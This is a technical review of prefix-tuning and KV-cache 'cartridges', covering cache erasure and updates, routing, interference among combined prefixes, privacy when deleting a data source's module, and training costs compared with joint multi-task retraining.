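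Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, study this problem for passages that a system wants to erase after the model has read them, such as an outdated search result or malicious instructions in an imported file. Later tokens can attend to the passage's own cache entries and to those of the text after it, which the passage has already influenced. Dropping only the passage's own entries therefore "can fail completely". Telling the model to disregard the passage is also unreliable, because the cached states stay unchanged and still affect the output. To remove the passage's influence exactly, the system has to keep the cache up to the passage and recompute everything after it. A prefix comes before everything else, so the operator has to clear the whole cache.

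Li, Liu and colleagues also offer a faster method, in which a trained module replaces the passage's entries with new ones that counteract its influence on the rest of the cache. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time this took rose by 29.6 per cent, while full recomputation time rose 17.6-fold. On tasks like those in its training, the method performed nearly as well as recomputation. But the entries that the passage influenced remain in the cache, and the only evidence that their effect has been cancelled is the model's behavior. That may be good enough for removing a misleading search result, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer that their data no longer plays any part in the conversation. The experiments also erased text, not trained prefixes, whose keys and values can lie well outside the range that text produces.

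Clearing the cache loses no information, though recomputing it takes time. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a model produces identical tokens after its cache is discarded and recomputed, since the keys and values are determined by the text and the weights. A trained prefix is an exception because there is no text from which to recompute it, so the operator must keep the prefix file to switch it on again.

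An update causes the same difficulty, because conversations in progress hold caches that the model computed under the old version. Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, tested this with LoRA adapters on two Qwen2.5 models. They counted an old cache as safe to reuse if the next-token probabilities barely changed, the most likely token stayed the same at least 99 per cent of the time, and the task score dropped by no more than 0.01. The system could reuse the old cache unchanged for 37 of the 72 kinds of update, but had to recompute some of the affected layers for 18 and all of them for 17. Reuse is therefore often harmless when the update improves the same module, but an operator can't assume so without testing. Because these criteria measure only quality, an update meant to get rid of something in the old prefix always requires a fresh cache.

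Text that the model wrote while a prefix was on stays in the conversation after the prefix is switched off. *SwiftCache* (2026) explains that a chat system handles each turn as a new request whose prompt contains everything said so far. Suppose a prefix holding patient records is on for the second turn, and the model's reply mentions a dosage. Even if the operator switches the prefix off and clears the cache before the third turn, the frozen model still reads the dosage in the transcript and can repeat it.

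How the operator should handle the transcript depends on why they switched the prefix off. If the prefix only set a style for restaurant descriptions, the old replies can stay. If the user has lost permission to see the records, the operator has to either remove the replies that drew on them, along with any user messages that quote those replies, or start a new conversation. The operator can also regenerate the old replies without the prefix, but the user's follow-up questions may then make little sense.

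Much of the recomputation is needed because the prefix sits at the front. Li and Liang also tried placing the trained vectors between the input and the output, which they call infix-tuning. The best infix scored 1.8 BLEU points below the prefix on restaurant descriptions. They attribute the gap to the infix's inability to affect how the model processes the input. That limitation is useful to an operator who switches modules often, because the input's cache stays exactly as the base model would have computed it. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to LoRA adapters, with a serving system that lets adapted models reuse the base model's cache. In conversations that switch between adapters, total response time was up to 58 times shorter than with standard LoRA.

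### Adding and removing task experts in MoTE

The closest experiment to adding and removing prefixes one by one uses a different kind of module. In *MoTE*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a model that answers questions about instructional videos. They replaced the feed-forward part of every layer in a small Llama model with several copies of itself. One copy runs for every query, and each of the others is an "expert" that runs only for its own task.

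Ali and colleagues used five tasks: naming the current step in the video, predicting the next step, naming the overall activity, predicting several future steps, and doing the same when the prompt gives the goal. They trained the expert for the current step first. They then added the other experts one at a time, training only the new one, and afterwards removed them in reverse order.

The current-step task scored 63.1 per cent at the start and at all eight later stages. The other tasks' reported scores also stayed the same for as long as their experts were in the model. With all five experts in place, average accuracy was 61.0 per cent, against 62.9 per cent for a model trained on the five tasks together.

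The design guaranteed these stable scores, because nothing that the retained tasks use had changed. Editing prefix A cannot affect prefix B for the same reason. The experiment is still a useful check that the software works as intended.

It is only an analogue and does not test prefixes. Each expert has about 805 million parameters, in a model that started with 1.2 billion, and the experts act in the feed-forward layers, where a prefix has no parameters. The shared parts of the model can also learn from a task's data. In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues first trained the model to narrate video and then added the five experts. Removing the narration expert would leave in place what the shared parts had learned from narration. Training a prefix in isolation on a frozen model does not change any shared parts.

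Ali and colleagues suggest removing experts "for compliance reasons", among others, but they did not measure how well the model could still do a task after its expert was removed. A related test suggests that the model may keep some of that ability.

### When the router picks the wrong module

In that test, Ali and colleagues swapped the weights of two experts and left the prompts and routes unchanged. This amounts to a router always sending each of the two tasks to the other's expert. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the swap.

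| Experts exchanged | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Current step and next step | 65.1 → 21.5 | 50.3 → 17.4 |
| Next step and several steps | 50.3 → 23.3 | 50.5 → 30.7 |
| Several steps and activity | 50.5 → 5.0 | 94.4 → 15.4 |
| Activity and several steps with goal | 94.4 → 16.0 | 54.2 → 5.4 |

The three tasks outside each pair kept exactly the same scores, so non-interference held throughout, even though the service was badly wrong for the two tasks in the pair. In the second row, multi-step prediction kept three fifths of its accuracy when the next-step expert handled it. If an operator removes one expert and its queries go to a similar one, much of the capability may therefore remain.

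The safest way to avoid such errors is to let the caller choose the prefix. A program that uses the model for one purpose can name the prefix in its request, much as Ali and colleagues supplied the task's identity in their main results, so the system doesn't have to infer the task from the query. But the caller has to know which prefix to use, and people typing into a chat window usually don't. Letting callers choose also gives them control over access, which is unacceptable if some prefixes hold confidential data.

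When data is confidential, prefixes should be selected by the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same query should get different answers depending on what the user may see, and that one approach is to train several adapters on data with different permissions. *Permit* (2026), another paper on access control, cites several systems of this kind, including AdapterSwap by Fleshman and Van Durme (2024). Selection depends on who the user is and not on the wording of the query, so rewording a request cannot load a forbidden prefix. But if a doctor has access to forty sets of records, the system still needs a way to pick the relevant one.

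The remaining option is a learned router, which infers the right module from the query itself. The router in *MoTE* turns the prompt and a short description of each expert into vectors and picks the expert whose description is closest to the prompt. The operator can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its description, without retraining the router. The router chose correctly for all 50 test prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a router with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent would still do so about one time in twenty. Ali and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write the prompts as paraphrases of the five tasks, and they acknowledge that the test does not cover ambiguous or mixed requests. Because the router always picks the closest expert, it cannot reject a query that fits none of them.

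In a service with confidential prefixes, a learned router that chooses without a permission check can disclose somebody else's records when it makes an error. If permissions narrow the list before the router chooses, the same error only gives the user a bad answer.

### What an irrelevant cartridge does to other queries

The guarantee about prefixes A and B concerns prefixes that are not loaded. A loaded prefix can affect anything the model does, including tasks it has nothing to do with. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, examined this for cartridges, the prefixes that stand in for long documents. A cartridge trains only on conversations about its document, so nothing in its training discourages it from changing the model's answers to other questions. With *F* and $F_Z$ again standing for the frozen model without and with cartridge *Z*, the harm to unrelated queries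 *q* is

$$
R^-(Z)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathfrak{D}\big(F(\cdot\mid q)\,\big\|\,F_Z(\cdot\mid q)\big)
$$

where $\mathfrak{D}$ is a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. An ideal cartridge would score zero.

Laguna and colleagues trained cartridges on four kinds of material: 16 merged research papers, the records of ten fictional patients, the Kalamang grammar book with its word list and examples, and 20 shorter narratives. The models were two versions of Qwen3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. They used four measures:

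- *Context fidelity* is performance on questions about the document.
- *General knowledge* is accuracy on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from two versions of MMLU, none of them about the document.
- *Instruction following* is the share of 541 prompts for which the reply meets requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
- *Context interference* is the share of the general-knowledge replies that invent a quotation from the document or claim that the document supplies the answer. A language model judges this, without regard to whether the answer is right. Merely mentioning the document does not count.

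On the long documents, cartridges did much better on the first measure, but worse on the other three, than methods that keep a selection of the document's ordinary cache entries. They disturbed the model even more than leaving the full document in the context unused. Neither a larger cartridge nor longer training reliably helped. On the short narratives, methods that need no training could match or beat cartridges on questions about the text, and cartridges still did damage elsewhere, so there is little reason to use one for a document of that length.

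The sample replies show how the loaded patient records interfered with unrelated questions. Asked when the Dalai Lama was born, the model quoted a sentence about a cancer patient and added to it the claim that the Dalai Lama was born in 1955 (the correct year is 1935). It cited "the medical record" in answering a question about the current in an LED lamp. Asked for a short biography of a man called John Doe, it wrote about a patient with pancreatic cancer. That reply met every formal requirement in the prompt and counted as a success for instruction following, which is a good reason to have the fourth measure. With real patients' records, a misrouted query could reveal medical details that nobody had asked for.

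Laguna and colleagues also tested whether the model would decline to answer when it lacked the information. They paired each cartridge with 50 questions about other documents from the same field. The frozen model declined between 36 and 98 per cent of the time when used alone, with the full document, or with two of the methods that keep ordinary cache entries. With a cartridge loaded, it declined at most 10 per cent of the time.

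This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Eyuboglu and colleagues that a Kalamang cartridge lowered accuracy on MMLU by less than half a point. They measured this on a different model, as a side result of a comparison with LoRA adapters. Laguna and colleagues used harder questions, asked for a written explanation with each answer and covered far more kinds of failure. I would give the newer study more weight, though nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap.

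### Routing and mixed training data as remedies

Laguna and colleagues found that telling the model to use the document only when it is relevant did not reliably improve anything. They then developed two remedies that work considerably better.

One is a router for each cartridge, which works as follows:

1. Run the query through the frozen model without the cartridge, and average the model's internal vectors at layer 18.
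2. Compare the result with stored vectors for questions that the model generated from the document during training, and take the average similarity to the ten closest.
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, load the cartridge and run the query again from the start. Otherwise, continue without it.

A rejected query gets exactly the base model's answer, because the system has left the cartridge out. The cost is a second pass over each accepted query, which is small when queries are short and answers long. (The stored vectors derive from the document, so an operator who deletes the cartridge has to think about them too.)

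On the three long document sets, the router accepted over 90 per cent of the relevant queries and rejected over 90 per cent of the unrelated ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the share of queries that are relevant. If 50 out of 1,000 queries concern the document, a router that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds loads the cartridge for 45 relevant queries and 95 unrelated ones, so about two thirds of the loads are mistakes.

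The operator can raise the threshold, but the router will then reject more relevant queries. Laguna and colleagues set theirs so that about 5 per cent of a held-out set of general prompts would pass. As they point out, this does not guarantee the same rate for other kinds of query, and it does not limit how many relevant queries the router rejects.

The other remedy changes the training. Laguna and colleagues mixed general-purpose prompts into the cartridge's training data and trained the cartridge to reproduce the probabilities the frozen model gives for those prompts without a cartridge. This adds a penalty for changing unrelated answers, which the original training lacked. Including 1 per cent of this data already brought a clear improvement. They settled on 5 per cent, which reduced performance on questions about the document little or not at all, while much larger shares began to interfere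 with learning the document. This method adds no work when the model answers queries, but it only brings the model closer to its original behavior and can miss kinds of request that the mixture covers poorly.

The remedies fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. If the router loads a cartridge when it shouldn't, a cartridge trained on mixed data should do less harm. Laguna and colleagues propose combining the remedies as future work.

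They tested each remedy in conversations that move from the document to an unrelated topic and back. The system reprocessed the whole conversation at each turn, with or without the cartridge, so no cache was left over from earlier turns. Both remedies kept their benefits. But the unrelated turns were general-knowledge questions and formatting tasks, so they did not test whether the model could still repeat what its earlier replies had disclosed.

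## Loading several prefixes at once

Some queries need more than one prefix. A doctor may ask which of two patients takes the higher dose, or a router may be unable to determine which of three documents a question is about. The operator can put several prefixes in front of the query, one after another. The software allows this because each prefix is a piece of key-value cache, and a system can join caches end to end. But prefixes that work well alone often perform poorly when combined. Interference is the performance loss that a loaded module causes in another module or in the frozen model's other abilities.

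### Two prefixes in one softmax

In the one-layer example, two tokens had exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, and a prefix position with a score of 4 took half of the attention. Adding a position from a second prefix, also with a score of 4, raises the total from 8 to 12, so the input's share falls from one half to one third. Each prefix also receives one third, compared with one half if it were loaded alone.

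In general, if $o$ is the layer's output without prefixes, $u^A$ and $u^B$ are the averages of each prefix's values, and $E$, $E^A$ and $E^B$ are the summed scores, the output is

$$
\tilde o=\frac{E\,o+E^A u^A+E^B u^B}{E+E^A+E^B}
$$

In the earlier example, a prefix with the value 0, here called A, lowered the layer's output from 8 to 4. A second prefix, B, has the value 12 and on its own raises the output from 8 to 10. With both loaded, the output is (8 + 0 + 12)/3, or about 6.7. Even loading a second copy of A instead of B would do damage, because the output would drop to about 2.7, and A was trained to produce 4.

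Dividing the prefixes' exponentiated scores by the number of prefixes would restore the input's share to one half. The output would then be 7, midway between 4 and 10, so each prefix would still have only half its effect. With 20 prefixes, each would have a twentieth of its effect.

Prefixes interfere more when their keys' scores are unequal. When each prefix is trained alone, its keys share the softmax only with the input's keys, so nothing puts the scores of different prefixes on a common scale. If A's key scores 400 and B's scores 4, A receives 98 per cent of the attention, even when the query is about B's document. Later layers make this worse because they compute their queries from an output that never occurred while either prefix was being trained.

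Like trained vectors, caches computed from ordinary text combine badly. In *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?*, Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) cut long inputs into chunks, had a version of Llama 3.1 8B compute a cache for each chunk separately, and joined the caches. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the joined caches scored 71.6 with 4,000 tokens of input, against 94.8 when the model read everything as one text. With 124,000 tokens and more than 200 chunks, the scores fell to 1.9 and 80.2.

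A chunk processed alone lacks the information its tokens would have taken from earlier chunks. The set-up may also have added to the loss, because Tachibana and colleagues put two positions filled with zeros between chunks, and these positions still receive attention. They link the largest errors in the keys mainly to these separators and to the tokens in each chunk that receive the most attention.

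Fine-tuning the model to expect separate chunks and recomputing 15 per cent of the cache raised the score at 124,000 tokens to 56.7. Neither method suits a store of trained prefixes, because the model has to stay frozen and the prefixes have no source text from which to recompute the cache.

### Image prompts that do not attend to each other

In *À-la-carte Prompt Tuning (APT)*, Bowman, Achille and colleagues (2023) found a way to load many separately trained modules into an image-labelling model without interference. They wanted a service in which each user chooses the data sources and predictions depend only on those sources. With *n* sources there are $2^n$ possible selections, far too many to train a model for each, so they trained one module per source and combined the modules on demand.

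The frozen model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. For every source, training produces a prompt, which is one extra vector at the input, and a small classifier that reads the prompt's vector after the last layer and gives a probability for each label. When a user selects a set *I* of sources, the system averages the predictions:

$$
\hat y_I=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\hat y^{(i)}
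$$

If the prompts simply sit side by side, every prompt can change the vectors of the image patches and of the other prompts. Bowman and colleagues prevent this by restricting which positions attend to which:

| Position | What it attends to |
|---|---|
| Image patches | Image patches only |
| A source's prompt | Image patches, itself and its own memory tokens |
| Memory tokens | Nothing |

The patches therefore pass through the model as if no prompt were there, and a prompt has the same final vector whether the system loads one source or fifty. However, a prompt can no longer influence how the model processes the image. Memory tokens partly compensate for this. They are five trained vectors per layer for each source, much like a short prefix, except that only that source's prompt attends to them.

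The mask also makes extra prompts cheap. With *N* patches and |*I*| sources, attention takes on the order of $N^2+(N+5)|I|$ comparisons per layer, because the image needs only one pass. Running a separate model for each source would take $|I|N^2$. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 patches, so 20 sources add about 3.5 per cent to the cost of the image alone, while 20 separate models would cost 20 times as much. Each source's trained vectors come to less than 0.06 per cent of the model's size. (That count leaves out the classifier, which can be larger than the vectors when there are many labels and which also has to go when the operator deletes the source.)

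To test the method, Bowman and colleagues split each of seven image collections into two random halves, trained a prompt on each half and combined the two. "Averaged" in the table means they averaged the numbers in the prompts and classifiers and ran the result as a single module. The last column gives results for one prompt trained on all the data. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Concatenated | Averaged | With the mask | Trained on all data |
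|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 84.5 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Pets | 93.8 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| Everyday objects | 91.1 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Birds | 85.2 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 84.6 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Cars | 60.3 | 26.1 | 70.7 | 81.2 |
| Aircraft | 56.5 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 71.0 |

The mask matched or beat plain concatenation on every dataset except pets, and it avoided the collapse that averaging caused on aircraft and cars. On those two datasets, it still scored about ten points lower than a single prompt trained on all the data. This comparison doesn't separate two causes of the gap. Each masked prompt was trained on only half of the examples, and the prompt trained on all of them also ran without the mask, so it could influence how the model processed the image.

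The good results on the other five collections are due in large part to the frozen model, because these collections resemble its pretraining data. Bowman and colleagues found that a bare classifier on the frozen model's output averaged 90.8 per cent on them without a prompt and 91.4 per cent with one. On aircraft and cars, a prompt raised the average from 59.7 to 76.1 per cent. Combining prompts therefore lost almost no accuracy on the collections where prompts made little difference, but lost more where the task depended on them. When the researchers used a model with different pretraining and split the data 20 ways, accuracy on birds was 46.2 per cent, against 83.9 per cent with the original model.

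### Removing 20 sources one by one

Bowman and colleagues also simulated a series of deletion requests. They split each collection into 20 random parts, trained a prompt on each part and then dropped the prompts one at a time. After they had dropped ten prompts, accuracy had fallen by about 5 points or less on most of the collections.

The mask guarantees that a deleted source no longer affects the predictions, because the remaining prompts never attended to it in training or in use. The experiment instead measured how useful the service remains after sources are deleted. It remained useful partly because the parts were random samples of one collection, so any ten of them cover nearly the same subjects as all 20. If only one source had pictures of helicopters, the service would lose its ability to recognise them when that source was deleted.

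Another of their experiments is closer to that situation. They divided 100 image classes into ten groups, trained a prompt on each group, and joined the lists of predicted labels instead of averaging them. This reached 83.6 per cent. Giving more weight to prompts whose training images resembled the new image raised it to 85.2 per cent. Each source's reference points for that comparison come only from its own images, but an operator removing a prompt would have to delete its reference points too.

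The mask does not carry over directly to a model that generates text. In such a model, a prefix works because the text tokens attend to it, and the mask blocks that attention. An operator could instead run the query once per prefix and average the next-token probabilities. This would keep the prefixes separate, but it would need a full pass for each one, and no single pass could compare both patients' records.

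### Conflicting claims about cartridges

When a system loads several cartridges at once, they have to share the text tokens' attention. Eyuboglu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that cartridges can be combined this way without joint training. They trained cartridges on the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, in four sizes from 512 to 4,096 positions, and tested all six pairs at each size with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions required information from both reports.

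The model gave substantially more probability to reference answers with two joined cartridges than with one of the two alone. The joined cartridges also did better than giving the model the text of the reports, cut off at the 128,000 tokens it can read. Each report is about 100,000 tokens long, so both alternatives lacked much of the information the questions called for. The result shows that two separately trained cartridges are better than one when a question needs both, but not how much the two interfere, since the comparison included neither a jointly trained pair nor a model able to read both reports in full.

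In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) put up to 20 cartridges in front of Qwen3 8B and got a very different result. (They write that the 2025 paper never explicitly tested its claim about combining cartridges, but this overlooks the experiment with the annual reports.) Their main test used LongHealth, with 20 patients and 400 multiple-choice questions, each about one patient. Each patient had a cartridge of about 585 positions, a twentieth of the record's length.

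In isolated training, only the right patient's cartridge was loaded. Joint training did the same for three quarters of the examples. For the rest, the researchers also loaded a random number of other patients' cartridges as distractors, and still trained the model to match the answers it gave with the right patient's record in its context. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Only the right cartridge loaded | All 20 loaded |
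|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 73.6 | 26.0 |
| Joint, with up to 10 active | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Joint, with up to 20 active | 79.0 | 77.8 |

The model scored 37.5 with no cartridge or record, so loading all 20 isolated cartridges, including the right one, was worse than loading nothing. Joint training with up to 20 active cartridges removed almost all of this damage, and changing the order of the cartridges made no difference. With 20 jointly trained cartridges, the model scored higher than the 65.5 it achieved with the patients' actual records, which it could read only in groups of ten.

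The two papers do not really contradict each other, because Eyuboglu and colleagues loaded two relevant cartridges, while Hardalov and colleagues loaded one relevant cartridge and 19 distractors. Patient records also look alike, so a question about one patient's medication probably matches keys in all 20 cartridges. If the attention scores are similar, the right cartridge gets half of the attention given to the prefixes when two are loaded, and a twentieth when 20 are loaded. The papers also differ in the model, the documents and the measure, and neither tested loading 3 to 19 isolated cartridges. An operator has some grounds for trying to join two of them, but would need to measure accuracy on questions about each document as well as on questions about both.

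The middle row of the table matters for a store that grows. Cartridges trained with at most ten active lost more than 20 points when the system loaded all 20, so the benefit of joint training did not generalize to twice the number. Hardalov and colleagues did not test adding a new cartridge to a finished set, and it would be risky to assume that the old cartridges would work well alongside one that was never loaded with them in training.

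Loading fewer cartridges reduces the problem. For collections of up to several hundred documents, Hardalov and colleagues used a search system to find the passages closest to the query and loaded only the cartridges of the documents containing them. On LongHealth, this matched the accuracy of putting the passages themselves in the context, using about a quarter as many positions. On a set of financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 52.8 per cent with five passages, which came from five reports on average, to 50.7 per cent with ten passages from nearly nine reports. Retrieving more passages cannot lower the chance of loading the right cartridge, so the drop suggests interference that joint training had not removed.

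Hardalov and colleagues also trained one large cartridge on all of the patients together, which scored 70.5 on LongHealth with 20,000 positions. Their headline comparison gives separate cartridges an unfair advantage because the system already knows which patient each question concerns. Loading all 20 separate cartridges at once is a fairer comparison, and they still scored higher, reaching 77.8 with fewer than 12,000 positions. Using separate cartridges apparently doesn't reduce accuracy, provided that they are trained together.

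### What one patient's questions do to another's cartridge

Joint training could keep each patient's data in that patient's cartridge if the distractors were frozen while they were loaded, but *Cartridges at Scale* does not freeze them. Hardalov and colleagues state that they "back-propagate through all active cartridges simultaneously", so a distractor that is visible for a training example receives a gradient from it. A cartridge receives no gradient from an example only if the mask hides it for that example or it is in storage at the time.

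The attention formula shows what such a gradient contains. Take a question about patient A, with patient B's cartridge loaded as a distractor. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error with respect to one attention head's output at position *i*, and $a_{is}$ the weight that position gives to position *s* of B's cartridge. The direct gradients for B's value and key at *s* are

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_i a_{is}\,g_i,\qquad
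\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_s}=\sum_i a_{is}\,\big(g_i\cdot(v_s-\tilde o_i)\big)\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}
$$

The queries $q_i$ come from the conversation about patient A, and $g_i$ depends on the correct answer to A's question. Training therefore moves B's keys along directions taken from A's questions, and B's values along directions taken from the model's errors in answering them. The size of each step is proportional to the attention B's cartridge receives, so the steps shrink as training reduces the attention given to distractors, but they reach zero only if that attention reaches zero.

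A gradient from A's data can change B's cartridge without storing A's prescriptions in it. The easiest way for training to reduce the error is to lower the scores that B's keys get on questions about A. Storing A's facts in B's cartridge would help little, because A's own cartridge is always loaded for those questions and B's usually isn't. This is a reason to expect little leakage of usable facts, but it does not prove there is none.

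Hardalov and colleagues loaded random subsets of the jointly trained cartridges and sorted the questions by whether the right patient's cartridge was among those loaded. Accuracy was 78 to 87 per cent when that cartridge was loaded and 27 to 31 per cent when it wasn't. They conclude that there is "a clear knowledge separation" between cartridges.

The low scores rule out that other patients' cartridges could stand in for the missing one, but they are weaker evidence that those cartridges hold no trace of its contents. Scores of 27 to 31 are below the 37.5 that the model reached with no cartridge, so the loaded cartridges must have pushed it towards wrong answers, perhaps with facts about other patients. That effect could easily hide a faint trace of the right answer. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a crude test for private data. Someone looking for such data would ask many questions, load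 one cartridge at a time and compare probabilities.

One could test this directly by training the whole set twice, with and without patient A, and checking whether the other 19 cartridges make A's actual prescriptions more probable when A is included. Hardalov and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how much personal content someone could extract from a trained cartridge.

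Joint training also improved accuracy when only the right cartridge was loaded, from 73.6 to 79.0 per cent. Training with distractors may make a cartridge more robust, but the other patients' data could also have produced this gain, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

### Making one prefix out of several

Some researchers avoid loading several prefixes by combining them into one beforehand. Dery, Tjandra and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, trained a language model to do this for pairs of tasks. The procedure is as follows:

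1. Train an ordinary prefix for each of the two source tasks on a frozen Gemma 3 4B.
2. Give both prefixes to a second copy of Gemma 3 4B, together with descriptions and examples of the source tasks and a text on how they relate to the new task.
3. Have this second model produce a new prefix, with 32 positions in the evaluation.
4. Load the new prefix into the frozen model and run it on examples of the new task.
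5. Send the error back through the frozen model and adjust the second model, so that it produces better prefixes.

Dery and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to create about 17,000 training tasks, each combining skills from two existing tasks. They then compared methods on 15 held-out tasks using Elo ratings, as in chess, counting the method with the lower prediction error on each task as the winner. Without any training on the new task, the generated prefixes did better than averaging the two source prefixes or joining them end to end, but putting examples of the new task in an ordinary prompt did better still. The method was clearly ahead only when the generated prefix was used as the starting point for further training on the new task.

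They also withheld parts of the second model's input. It was rated 1455 with only the source prefixes, 1622 with only the text, and 1714 with both, so the text mattered more. Under the Elo formula, the 92-point gain from adding the source prefixes to the text corresponds to winning about 63 per cent of comparisons, so the prefixes helped on somewhat more than half of the tasks. The rating does not measure how much the predictions improved.

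The new prefix has a fixed length and doesn't share the softmax with any other prefix, which removes the crowding. But it is a separate file derived from both sources, so if the operator deletes one source prefix, the combined prefix still contains what came from it. The model that generated the combined prefix may also retain information from the deleted source if that source was among its training tasks.

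*Towards Zero-Shot Functional Compositionality of Language Models* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal, has a similar weakness. It passes two task prefixes through an extra attention layer to get a prefix for the combined task. The layer starts with random weights, so it has to be trained on examples of combined tasks. The tasks also share one helper network, which generates their prefixes and is trained on data from every task.

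Pouramini and Faili (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Optimized Multi-Task Prompt Tuning*, planned for sharing from the start. They used soft prompts on T5-base, a small language model from Google, and built each task's prompt from two kinds of part. Every task has a private prompt $P_u$, which only its own examples change, and all tasks draw on a common pool of source prompts $P_s$, which every task's examples change. One way of combining them is a weighted sum:

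$$
P_t=P_u+\sum_s w_{ts}\,P_s
$$

The weights $w_{ts}$ set how much task *t* uses each source prompt. In the other two versions, the private prompt multiplies either this sum or a concatenation of the source prompts. With eight training examples for each of eight language-understanding tasks, ordinary separate prompts averaged 63.4 per cent, while the three combined versions averaged between 74.3 and 76.0 per cent. Tasks similar to each other gained the most. As Pouramini and Faili added source prompts, the concatenated version got steadily worse, while the summed versions, whose length stays the same, were less affected.

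They also switched off parts of the finished prompts. On a task that asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, the source prompt alone was right 30 per cent of the time and the private prompt alone 34 per cent, both about as good as guessing. Together they reached 62 per cent. Deleting the private prompt would therefore largely disable this task, but the source prompts, which other tasks would still use, would retain the influence of the task's examples.

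### The choice between isolated and joint training

Isolated training keeps each source's data in its own file, but the model performed worse with 20 cartridges loaded than with none. Joint training brought accuracy with all 20 loaded to within about a point of the best single-cartridge result, but it lets one patient's questions change another patient's file.

How much this matters depends on who owns the data. If all the documents are a company's own product manuals, mixing does no harm, and joint training is the obvious choice. If the documents belong to several hospitals, the operator could train each hospital's cartridges jointly, but separately from those of other hospitals. The operator could then cleanly delete a hospital's whole group of cartridges but not an individual cartridge, so removing one patient would mean retraining that hospital's other cartridges.

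Freezing the distractors solves half of the problem. Suppose the operator trains B's cartridge first, then trains A's with B's loaded but frozen. Training on A's questions can't change B's cartridge, so nothing from A remains in it after A is deleted. But training also adjusted A's cartridge to work alongside B's, and deleting B does not undo that.

A more promising approach would be to train each private cartridge alongside frozen cartridges made from public documents, such as encyclopedia articles. Some training questions would be about the private document, with the public cartridges as distractors. Others would be about the public documents, with the private cartridge as the distractor, which would also train it to take little attention when it is irrelevant. No private document's data would reach another private cartridge. Laguna and colleagues already do something similar with one cartridge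 at a time, using mixed training data that penalises a cartridge for changing unrelated answers.

None of the papers on combining cartridges tests this arrangement, and it might not work well enough. Medical records resemble each other far more than they resemble encyclopedia articles, so the operator would probably need public or invented records as distractors. The number of distractors would also matter, because cartridges trained with ten active did badly in a set of 20.

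## Costs compared with multi-task retraining

In multi-task retraining, an operator trains one set of weights on the data of all tasks together and repeats the training whenever the set of tasks changes. This requires no separate modules or router, and there are no prefixes to interfere with one another. Whether a store of prefixes is better depends on what we compare: training, storage, accuracy, serving, or the benefit of learning related tasks together.

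### Why freezing the model saves so little time

Prefix-tuning trains about a thousandth as many parameters as fine-tuning, but it reduces training time much less. In Li and Liang's experiments, one epoch (a single pass over the training data) on 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix-tuning and about 0.3 hours with fine-tuning.

A training step has three parts, which cost roughly the same:

1. Run the example forward through the model.
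2. Send the gradient back through the layers to find out how each layer's activations affect the error.
3. Use the result to calculate a gradient for every weight.

Fine-tuning requires a forward pass, backpropagation through the activations, and computation of the weight gradients. Prefix-tuning skips the gradients for the frozen weights, but it must still backpropagate to the first layer, where the prefix has trained keys and values. If the three parts take equal time, prefix-tuning would take two-thirds as long as fine-tuning, which is exactly the ratio Li and Liang measured. This count is too rough to expect an exact match, but it explains why a smaller prefix would not train much faster.

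Sun, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Unfreeze with Care*, tested prefixes on semantic parsing, which turns a request to a voice assistant into a tree of labels that software can act on. To let the backward pass stop early, they put prefixes in only the top two layers of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output. Accuracy was 41 per cent, compared with 67 to 69 per cent when every layer had prefixes.

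Freezing the model saves more memory than time. AdamW, the training algorithm that Li and Liang used, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium therefore requires storing about 690 million extra numbers, while prefix-tuning needs the averages only for the short vectors and the helper network.

### Adding an eleventh task

Suppose a service has ten tasks and adds an eleventh, each task has 22,000 examples, training takes ten epochs, and training time grows linearly with the number of examples. At Li and Liang's speeds, training a prefix for the eleventh task takes 10 epochs × 0.2 hours = 2 hours. Retraining one model on all eleven tasks takes 11 tasks × 10 epochs × 0.3 hours = 33 hours.

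| Change | Separate prefixes | Joint retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add an eleventh task | 2 hours | 33 hours |
| Update one of the eleven | 2 hours | 33 hours |
| Remove one of the eleven | None | 30 hours |
| Replace the base model | 22 hours | 33 hours |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from not retraining on the other ten tasks, which accounts for a factor of 11. Freezing the weights accounts for a further factor of 1.5. Any separately trained module would also give the factor of 11, as would a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for the new task, which takes 3 hours.

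The advantage of prefixes also depends on how often the tasks change. If tasks arrive one at a time and the operator retrains after each, joint retraining takes 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 11) = 198 hours in total, compared with 22 hours for eleven prefixes. If the operator waits until all eleven tasks are ready, joint retraining takes 33 hours. Joint retraining is therefore much more practical for a service that changes once a year than for one that changes every week.

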